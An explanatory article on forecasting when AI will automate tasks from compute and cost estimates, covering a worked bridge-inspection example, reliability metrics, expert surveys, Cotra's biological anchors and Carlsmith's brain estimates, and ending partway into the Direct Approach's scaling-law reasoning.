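# Forecasting When Tasks Will Be Automated: Cost and Compute Estimates and Their Upper Bounds

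## What is being forecast and how to state the question

Compute-based forecasting estimates when machines will be able to do a given piece of human work. A forecaster chooses a task and one technical method that might do it, estimates how much computation or money the method would need, and projects when somebody will be able to afford that much. The task can be as small as reading a meter from a photograph, or the target can be as large as *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The approach is attractive because the price of computing and the size of the largest AI training runs both have long records that a forecaster can extend, while no comparable record exists for intelligence itself.

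Much of the disagreement between published forecasts arises because people use the same name for different events. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means software that can do or learn whatever a human can, but that it is unclear whether such software has to surpass every human, the top tenth or the median. Epoch AI prefers to forecast when tasks will be automated, partly because a set of narrow programs could change the world before any single general system exists.

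### The method in one example

A *task* is a unit of work with a stated input, output and standard of success. In bridge inspection, for example, the input could be drone footage of one road bridge, the output a list of the cracks that need repair, and the standard agreement with a panel of engineers on 99 bridges out of 100 (an invented figure). A *job* contains many tasks. The bridge inspector also schedules visits, deals with contractors and signs the report. A *route* is one technical method by which a machine could come to do the task, such as training a large neural network on video and then tuning it on footage that engineers have marked up.

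Forecasters measure the compute a route needs in *FLOP*. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. *Training compute* is the total FLOP used to produce the model, and the developer pays for it once. *Running compute*, or inference compute, is the FLOP the finished model uses each time it does a piece of work, so every bridge adds to it. The *compute requirement* is the training compute a route would need to automate a task with the algorithms of a stated year. Suppose it is 10²⁷ FLOP with the algorithms of 2026.

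The *compute price* converts FLOP into dollars. Epoch AI put it at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023, but this example uses 10¹⁸ to simplify the arithmetic. Training then costs 10²⁷ / 10¹⁸ = 10⁹ dollars, or $1 billion. If the finished model uses 10¹⁹ FLOP on each bridge, running it costs $10 per bridge.

Suppose the model would save the inspection firms $10 million and they would pay at most that much for it. The training bill is then two *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) too high. Cheaper hardware closes part of the gap. Suppose the cost of a FLOP falls by a fifth each year, so that a dollar buys 1.25 times as much compute. *Algorithmic progress*, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, closes the rest. Suppose it halves the requirement each year. (Epoch AI cites an estimate of one halving about every nine months on ImageNet, an image-recognition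 test, but warns that progress on one narrow test may overstate progress in general.) Together, the two trends divide the cost of the training run by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 each year, bringing it to about $10 million after five years.

In general, let R be the compute requirement in the base year, P the FLOP per dollar in that year, B the budget, g the yearly gain from algorithms and h the yearly gain in FLOP per dollar. The wait in years is

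t = log(R / (P × B)) / log(g × h)

which for the bridges is log(100) / log(2.5), or about 5.0.

Forecasters often count algorithmic progress as part of the compute supply. They measure supply in *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. The requirement then stays fixed as the supply grows. In 2031 the firms' $10 million buys about 3 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP, but algorithms are by then 32 times as efficient as in 2026, so the run amounts to about 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

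At these rates, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the compute and still predict roughly the right five-year period. The 10²⁷ figure also applies to only one method. Somebody may first find another that needs less compute, perhaps a small network that only looks for cracks. For that reason, people often read such an estimate as an *upper bound*, which the true requirement cannot exceed, or more cautiously as a *soft upper bound*, which the true requirement probably does not exceed, given assumptions that could fail.

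Every route needs more than compute. The bridge model also needs footage that engineers have marked up, which may be scarce. Epoch AI argues that compute will usually limit automation before data does in work that deals with information, but it allows that a shortage of high-quality data could delay some essential tasks. Bridge inspection might well be one of them.

### How large the unit of work is

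A forecaster can take the whole bridge as the unit, or a single photograph, or the inspector's entire job. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use units about as small as anyone has. They assume that human work breaks down into "atomistic" tasks, far smaller than the entries in the US government's database of occupations. For example, one of the database's entries for economists is teaching the theories of economics, which Korinek and Suh break into planning, recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions, grading problem sets, and other tasks as small as reading the expressions on students' faces.

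Korinek and Suh then rank the atomistic tasks by how many FLOP a machine needs to perform each one. They assume an automation index, a threshold of complexity below which machines can do a task and above which only people can. The index rises as computing grows. A forecaster cannot infer a task's compute requirement from how hard people find it. An arithmetic operation takes a basic computer one FLOP but probably takes a human brain the equivalent of billions, while walking over uneven ground feels effortless but requires a great deal of computation. Korinek and Suh define complexity by the compute needed to perform a task, but they cite the growth of training compute among the trends behind their index, and the two do not necessarily grow together.

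Small units of work stay the same even as occupations change. Prompt engineering looks like a new occupation, but Korinek and Suh point out that its parts (drafting a text, reading the output, deciding whether to try again) all existed before generative AI. However, small units make automation look closer than it is. If a task has 20 steps and a machine gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets the whole task right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), assuming that failures are independent and no step catches another's mistake. To get the whole task right 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

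OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on a computer, finish research tasks without human intervention. The figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded less often at longer tasks. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates differed more between kinds of work than between lengths, so a forecast about "research tasks" in general can miss large differences. From August 1 to October 18, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

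All of this is "AI research". A forecaster who asks when agents will automate it, using a 75% threshold, gets the answer "already" for the first kind of work and an unknown later year for the second. An average over the two would mostly reflect how much of each kind was included. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed to capability alone.

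### How often the machine has to be right

The bridge standard was a success rate of 99 in 100. If it had been 9 in 10, and reaching that had taken a tenth of the compute, the forecast date would have been two and a half years earlier. Whether higher reliability takes that much more compute varies from task to task, but a success rate is ambiguous even before anyone estimates the compute needed to reach it.

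Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants, which lets the researchers score the same models by several rules:

- With one try at each prompt, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time.
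- When a success somewhere among repeated tries is enough, all five scored 100%.
- When a model has to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Across all 18 models, scores were 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher under the lenient rule than under the strict one. The top models are at or near the maximum score under the lenient rule. But someone who wants to leave a machine unattended needs the strict rule, under which even the best model fails about one family in thirteen.

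Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the 85.8% does not estimate reliability on everyday work, though the size of the gap between the rules does carry over. The failures also cluster, so multiplying error rates as if they were independent, as in the 20-step calculation above, is only a rough guide. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning at the time of answering helped much less there than on text and symbolic problems. More running compute may therefore not provide the missing reliability for a route that depends on spotting cracks in video.

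### What help and setup the machine gets

OpenAI's percentages count only work that agents finished alone. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier set of OpenAI figures, reports that over six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention. Including tasks with interventions therefore more than doubles the success rate in that band.

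Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by the human time they take and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of the company's research work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, presumably the ones they thought an agent could manage. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show which company is closer to automating its research.

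The setup of the task raises the same problem, but less visibly. The bridge model might get footage from a drone that flew a path designed for the model, in good light, after an engineer had marked the suspect areas. Each of these makes the task easier and moves some of the work back to people. Forecasters have to specify which of them they allow, or people will argue about whether the first impressive demonstration counts.

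### Which event carries the date

A task is *demonstrated* when a machine first does it to the stated standard. With the figures above, a laboratory with a billion dollars to spend on a showpiece could demonstrate bridge inspection this year. The task becomes *cost-effective* when the machine does it for less than a person would, including the cost of training the model. In the example, this break-even point comes about five years later. The task is *adopted* when the model inspects most bridges, which depends on insurers, procurement rules and whether a transport ministry accepts a report that no engineer has signed. The compute arithmetic helps forecast demonstration and cost-effectiveness, but it is almost no help in forecasting adoption.

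The lag can be large even when the product is the same. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven outside it, even though the number of active outside users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Some tasks may never be automated, even after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh give the example of work by priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society may choose to keep human.

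The best evidence that a question's wording changes the forecast date comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 among researchers who publish at the top AI venues. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

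Those two events ought to be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to name an occupation they could not do. If anything, full automation of labor should come first. The survey put it 69 years later, and the gap was even wider in the 2022 round, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Compute cannot explain the gap, since 69 years of progress at the rates in the bridge example would cover a requirement about 10²⁷ times larger, though nobody would expect those rates to last that long. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of a whole person with responsibilities and colleagues, while "task" suggests something short. The gap is much narrower between the dates by which the researchers gave each event a 10% chance, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

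Both questions concern what is feasible. The definition refers to machines that "could be built", which need not be in use anywhere, so it does not support adoption as the explanation for the later date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless gives that explanation, describing full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

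A later round of the survey, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of people, most of whom had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. They were given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, and half of them expected it by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' median.

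Forecasts from 2026 spread just as widely, and these also differ in their definitions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote down its definition before forecasting. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the shorter timelines, for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", and assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

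| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Same survey | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP panel, in Lee | AI beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | 2027 |
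| *State of AI Report*, in Lee | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |

The LEAP event is easier to achieve than high-level machine intelligence in three respects: it excludes physical work, the machine can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and it can cost more than a person. It is harder in one respect, because the machine has to beat leading experts. The median forecast for the LEAP event is still three years later than the researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence. Differences in wording and respondents both contribute to this gap, but the dates alone don't show how much each contributes.

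Lifland and colleagues define the event as a company's choice, which is useful because the choice reflects quality, cost and reliability at once. Researchers can also ask real people about a milder version of it. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, described by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, which is far less than giving up everyone.

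An event can be vivid, and even testable, but barely constrain the estimate of the compute it requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use a similar event for programming, the "Automated Coder". They had set the effective compute it requires from time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They concede that they do not know which horizon corresponds to the event, or whether any finite one does.

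### What a well-stated question specifies

Lee notes that when the *State of AI Report* scores its own past predictions, it counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them were met. Scoring this way requires writing them down beforehand. For the bridges, the conditions might read as follows.

1. The input, the output and the range of cases: drone footage of any road bridge in the country, and a list of the cracks that need repair.
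2. The unit of work: one whole bridge, which is more than a photograph and less than an inspector's job.
3. The success rate and the rule for counting it: agreement with a panel of engineers on 99 bridges in 100, on the first try, with the bridges picked at random.
4. The help and setup allowed: ordinary footage, standard measuring software, and no human intervention after upload.
5. The cost ceiling and what goes into it: running compute plus a share of training, for less than an inspector charges.
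6. The event: the first year in which a model meets items 3 to 5 together. First demonstration and majority use are separate questions with separate dates.
7. For the compute estimate only, the route and the year of its algorithms: a large video network with 2026 algorithms. The question itself leaves the route open, because a cheaper method would count just as well.
8. The background conditions: no ban, no deliberate slowdown, no war that cuts off the supply of chips.
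9. The form of the answer: the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, or else the chance of it by a fixed year. AI Impacts uses both forms.
10. The judge: a named engineering body that runs the test and publishes the result.

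## Estimating training compute from the human brain

The bridge example used an invented requirement of 10²⁷ FLOP. For work that no machine can yet do, forecasters have to estimate the requirement, and many have based their estimates on the human brain, the only system known to do the work.

Early brain-based forecasts compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, whose computations scientists understand better than the rest of the brain's, to estimate that a whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, with human-level AI arriving at about the same time. In 2001, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. *Biology-Inspired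 AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recounts both forecasts to argue against them. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate in 2008, close to his projected date, but human-level AI did not follow.

Moravec and Kurzweil compared computers with the compute needed to run a brain. A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software, and in machine learning, training produces that software and takes far more compute than running it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec and Kurzweil knew that software was a problem and argued separately that it would be solved. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI), instead included training compute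 in the forecast. Carlsmith and Cotra both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and her estimate starts from his.

### The brain's running compute

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance. He gives most weight to adding up the computation done by the brain's parts. In a simplified version, the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as about one FLOP, for a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Uncertainty about each of those numbers widens the estimate to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

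Carlsmith's other methods serve mostly as checks. One, Moravec's, starts with a region that machines can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scales up to the whole brain. Another uses the brain's energy budget and the physical minimum energy needed to erase a bit to set a ceiling on how much computing the brain could be doing. The last uses the brain's internal communication bandwidth, and Carlsmith did not examine it closely.

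He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He calls the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts he consulted may favour low estimates. The figures are also only estimates of how much computing would be enough. It is harder to show that a smaller amount would fail, and the brain's way of doing a task may not be the one that needs the least computing.

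By this estimate, sufficient hardware existed before 2020, but there was no trained model to run on it. Carlsmith lists a chip that ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. Ten of them would match his central figure for about $100,000, if memory and communication between the chips kept up.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra asks how much compute it would take to train a single transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Her main argument has four steps.

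1. *Running compute (F).* Cotra multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ by ten, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The model therefore uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, the time in which it handles as much data as a person handles in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is three or four words' worth of processing.
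2. *Parameters (P).* These are the adjustable numbers that training sets, loosely comparable to synapses. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and the speed of human speech, reading and reactions suggests that a model would process somewhere between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
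3. *Data points.* Larger networks need more examples. Cotra uses the formula K × P^α, and in a worked example sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters the result is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter.
4. *Horizon length (H).* This is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to learn whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Each data point lasts that long.

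Multiplying them together gives

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

With these values, each second of horizon requires 10¹⁶ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report and the argument that followed it, rounds the total for a horizon of H seconds to H × 10³⁰ FLOP. The dollar figures below use the price Cotra assumes for 2020, 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she calls optimistic.

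| Horizon | H in seconds | Training compute (H × 10³⁰) | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 | 10³⁰ FLOP | $10 trillion |
| One hour | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10³³ FLOP | $36 quadrillion |
| One year | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 3.2 × 10³⁷ FLOP | $320 quintillion |

The shorthand agrees well with the report. Cotra splits the possible horizons into three ranges whose midpoints are about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. The shorthand gives 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP for these, and her medians are 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸. The unrounded 6.5 × 10³⁰ fits less well, overshooting her short-horizon median about twentyfold. An exact match would be surprising, because Cotra combines probability distributions, including uncertainty in K and α, instead of multiplying central values. Epoch AI's summary of her report lists 10³² for the short range and 10³⁷ for the long one, so a tenfold difference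 in any of these numbers is not very significant.

### Six hypotheses and their weights

Cotra uses this chain for three "neural network" hypotheses, one for each horizon range, and adds three others that use biology differently. The weight she gives each hypothesis is her probability that the minimum compute needed with 2020 methods is close to that hypothesis's estimate.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
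|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
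| Evolution | All computing by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than all of these | None | None | 10% |

The lifetime hypothesis estimates training compute from the computation a human brain performs during childhood. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what the AI company DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft. Cotra raises the figure about a thousandfold, partly because babies may be born with knowledge from evolution and partly because neural networks need far more experience than people. For example, OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which is about 3,000 years of human reading.

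Even 10²⁷ FLOP seemed too low to Cotra. Large companies could have paid for a training run near that size, and somebody probably would have tried one if it had been likely to produce a transformative model. She therefore gives no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removes about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, raises its median to 10²⁸ FLOP, and is one reason she gives it a low weight. It removes only about 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's probability.

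Under the genome hypothesis, the model still uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might do the same. Testing a genome takes a lifetime, so Cotra gives each data point a horizon of one to 32 years. She doubts that anyone could quickly design such a model, because it would have to do millions of FLOP per parameter, compared with 1 to 100 for ordinary networks. She thinks the genome is more useful as a hint about how many long-horizon examples an ordinary network might need.

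Cotra tests the genome hypothesis on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. If the model needs a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which puts it somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, the neural network formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost $200 million in 2020, so it is unsurprising that nobody had built one. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, and if training instead takes one data point per byte of genome, the cost drops below $3 million. Somebody should have succeeded already at that price, which Cotra counts as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. Astral Codex Ten adds that a Japanese plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours, and that much of the human genome relates to other parts of the body, such as the kidneys.

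The last 10% of the probability covers the possibility that even as much computing as evolution used would not be enough. Cotra says she could see a case for 25% but not for 50%, because neural networks have learned to recognise objects and control movement with a tiny fraction of the computing that evolution used to produce the same abilities.

The three hypotheses that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, and adding the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65%. The median of the combined distribution therefore falls in the medium-horizon range, probably around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP. The weights are judgments, as Cotra acknowledges, and she averages the hypotheses even though developers would presumably take whichever route turned out to need the least compute. The distribution is also extremely wide, because its components have medians up to 13 orders of magnitude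 apart and each spans several more.

### How much rests on the horizon

Two large sources of uncertainty in the training estimate are the brain's computing power and the horizon length. Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A model with ten times the running compute also has ten times the parameters, and so needs about six times the data (10^0.8). The four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range therefore become about seven in training compute. The horizon length ranges over nine orders of magnitude. Cotra names it as her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that her report's technical reviewers found this part the most contentious.

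Cotra argues for a long horizon on the grounds that a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard training procedure, which adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch of examples, is still far less efficient than that after decades of use. Developers might therefore have to train a model to be a good learner, which researchers call *meta-learning*. Evolution did something like this to animals, over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to see which of two similar brains learns better, each data point in training might have to last as long.

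There are several ways around this. A person who understands a job can reward good steps immediately, the way adults praise a child for brushing teeth long before any benefit shows. Many long tasks also break down into short ones. In Karnofsky's example, a model might write an essay by repeatedly doing a much shorter task, "write a good next sentence". A system can also sometimes succeed without mastering the long-range part of a task. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

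Most real training would mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. The second case requires about 150,000 times as much compute as the first, and nobody knows how to find q for a task that no machine has learned.

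The horizon is often easier to guess for a single narrow task. Cotra's example is answering customer service calls. The horizon is very unlikely to be longer than a call, which lasts a few minutes, and is probably much shorter, because much of the training goes into learning to produce sensible English. She thought short-horizon training with methods close to those of 2020 could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work. Finding cracks in bridge footage also has a short horizon, because the model's answer can be checked immediately against the engineers' markings. Neither task obviously needs a brain-sized model, so a forecaster can lower F and P as well.

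Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines whether, as a general rule, training compute depends on model size, raised to the same power for every task, and on the task's horizon length. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so their horizons could differ by eight orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that forecasters can't use the rule in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI, though its author calls this conclusion weak.

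The right horizon length is hard to choose partly because it depends on how developers train the model. They can do most of the training on short tasks and add a little on long ones, or start with easy versions of a task and build up. Someone learning to run a company gets most of the relevant feedback long before the company succeeds or fails. Using the full horizon of a long task therefore overestimates the compute, but no one has a method for dividing the task into shorter pieces and weighting them.

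The other reason is that measurement is difficult. If the hypothesis is right, the exponent that links data to model size should be the same across tasks, but published measurements vary widely. Epoch suspects that many of them are wrong, even though they come from leading laboratories. It still thinks it more likely than not that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which means an exponent of 1 rather than the 0.8 in Cotra's example. The effect of this change is small. Cotra's model has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so if the two formulas agree at GPT-3's size, an exponent of 1 makes the data requirement about 4.4 times as large (1,700^0.2). The effect of the horizon is harder to measure, because only a few organisations could do so accurately, and only for existing training methods. In the discussion under the study, its author suggests keeping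 Cotra's broad spread of horizons and perhaps leaning towards the short end.

Language models are the main evidence for leaning toward short horizons. Their basic training has a horizon of one token, because they learn by predicting the next token, yet what they learn carries over to much longer tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues instead that recent progress rules out the "seconds" hypothesis, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But this confuses two quantities with similar names. A time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length is how long the model has to wait for feedback during training. If a model that learned mostly from one-token predictions can finish an hour's work, then training with short horizons is enough for longer tasks than the long-horizon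 argument implied. The evidence is confounded, because developers also train these models on longer tasks, and it doesn't show that the same approach will extend to projects that take a year.

The retrospective also reports that keeping only the hypothesis of a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's forecast. Her dates went wrong mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

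The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that tying the model's size to the brain means an improvement in training can push the forecast later. Researchers found after 2020 that developers had been training their networks on too little data for their size. Correcting this mistake gives better models for the same compute, which should bring transformative AI closer. In Cotra's chain it makes the date later, because the brain estimate still fixes the number of parameters and each one now needs more data. The chain requires a model that takes a certain amount of compute to run, however capable smaller models become.

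### Do brains and machines use computation alike?

Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, thinks the method fails whichever biological quantity it uses. He compares it to predicting that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because the brain runs on about that much power. That prediction sounds silly because people know a little about how brains and chips use energy, and can see how different the two are. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems also use computation in very different ways, and that estimating compute from the brain only sounds more reasonable because we know so little about how either one uses it.

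Yudkowsky names some differences between brains and chips. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not true in general. Chips have a similar advantage in precision, because synapses are noisier than transistors. Yudkowsky concludes from these differences, and from the general wastefulness of biology, that skilled enough designers could build a human-level mind with less computing than the brain uses. He thinks the amount required falls as designers learn more, but the amount at any given level of knowledge is unknown, and a forecaster can't find it by measuring the brain.

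Astral Codex Ten quotes Karnofsky's reply to the point about watts. He says he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI performance improved steadily with useful power consumption, if AI had shown insect-like abilities at about the power level of insects, if machines were beginning to see and recognise speech as they came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. Computation comes much closer to meeting those conditions than electricity does. More training compute has produced better models with some regularity, whereas computers that draw 20 watts have been common for decades, so their existence doesn't help a forecaster.

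The insect comparison is only rough support. Karnofsky describes an attempt to list the most impressive things honeybees can do, which found that AI systems with comparable computing power could apparently do them too. Yudkowsky objects that if matching an animal's computing power made it easy to match the animal's abilities, the supercomputers of Moravec's day should have had the agility and eyesight of spiders, and they did not. Cotra's framework, unlike Moravec's, can explain this by the fact that no one had trained those supercomputers.

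Another reply is based on how other technologies compare with their natural counterparts. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, found that human inventions usually did worse, by about one to three orders of magnitude in energy use and three to five in production cost. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a reason to keep the brain as a guide and widen the error bars by a few orders of magnitude. These ratios can change, though. Solar panels were once far less efficient than plants and may end up far more efficient, so a gap measured in 2020 is weak evidence of the gap in 2040.

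These replies are more convincing for running compute than for training compute. Carlsmith says only that about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough with the right software, and Yudkowsky, who expects that less would do, does not dispute this. For training, biological estimates range from 10²⁴ FLOP, if the right comparison is one childhood, to 10⁴¹ FLOP, if it is all of evolution, and nothing in the brain itself shows where in that range a machine's training should fall. At the rates in the bridge example, where each factor of ten takes about two and a half years, those 17 orders of magnitude amount to 43 years. Cotra narrows the range using evidence from training actual networks, which improves with every new model.

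## Estimating training compute from scaling laws

The Direct Approach estimates training compute using only measurements of trained networks, without reference to the brain. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a report for Epoch AI, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much compute it would take to train a model whose output a skilled judge could hardly distinguish from a skilled person's. If the judge can find no difference, they argue, the model must be at least as competent as the person, because the judge would be able to tell less competent output apart.

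A model's *k-performance* is how much output a judge has to see, on average, before deciding with a stated confidence whether it came from the model or from a human expert. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to recognise a chess program. Most games are shorter than that, so the program can pass for a grandmaster in almost any single game and presumably plays about as well as one. For transformative AI, the task is scientific research, and the relevant length is roughly that of a research paper.

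### What the scaling law measures

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this version in 2022, after training over 400 models. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the larger model they then built from their results. The term with N is the loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow, so the loss approaches E.

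Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. This minimum loss is the *entropy* of the text, and Barnett and Besiroglu take E to be an estimate of it. The remainder, L − E, is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model. It is the average, over tokens that people wrote, of ln(p/q), where p is the probability that a person would write that token and q is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the human ones.

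### How many tokens a judge needs

Imagine a perfect judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text one token at a time.

1. The judge starts with even odds that a person wrote the text, which is a score of zero.
2. For each token, the judge adds ln(p/q) to the score. If a person did write the text, the score rises by L − E per token on average.
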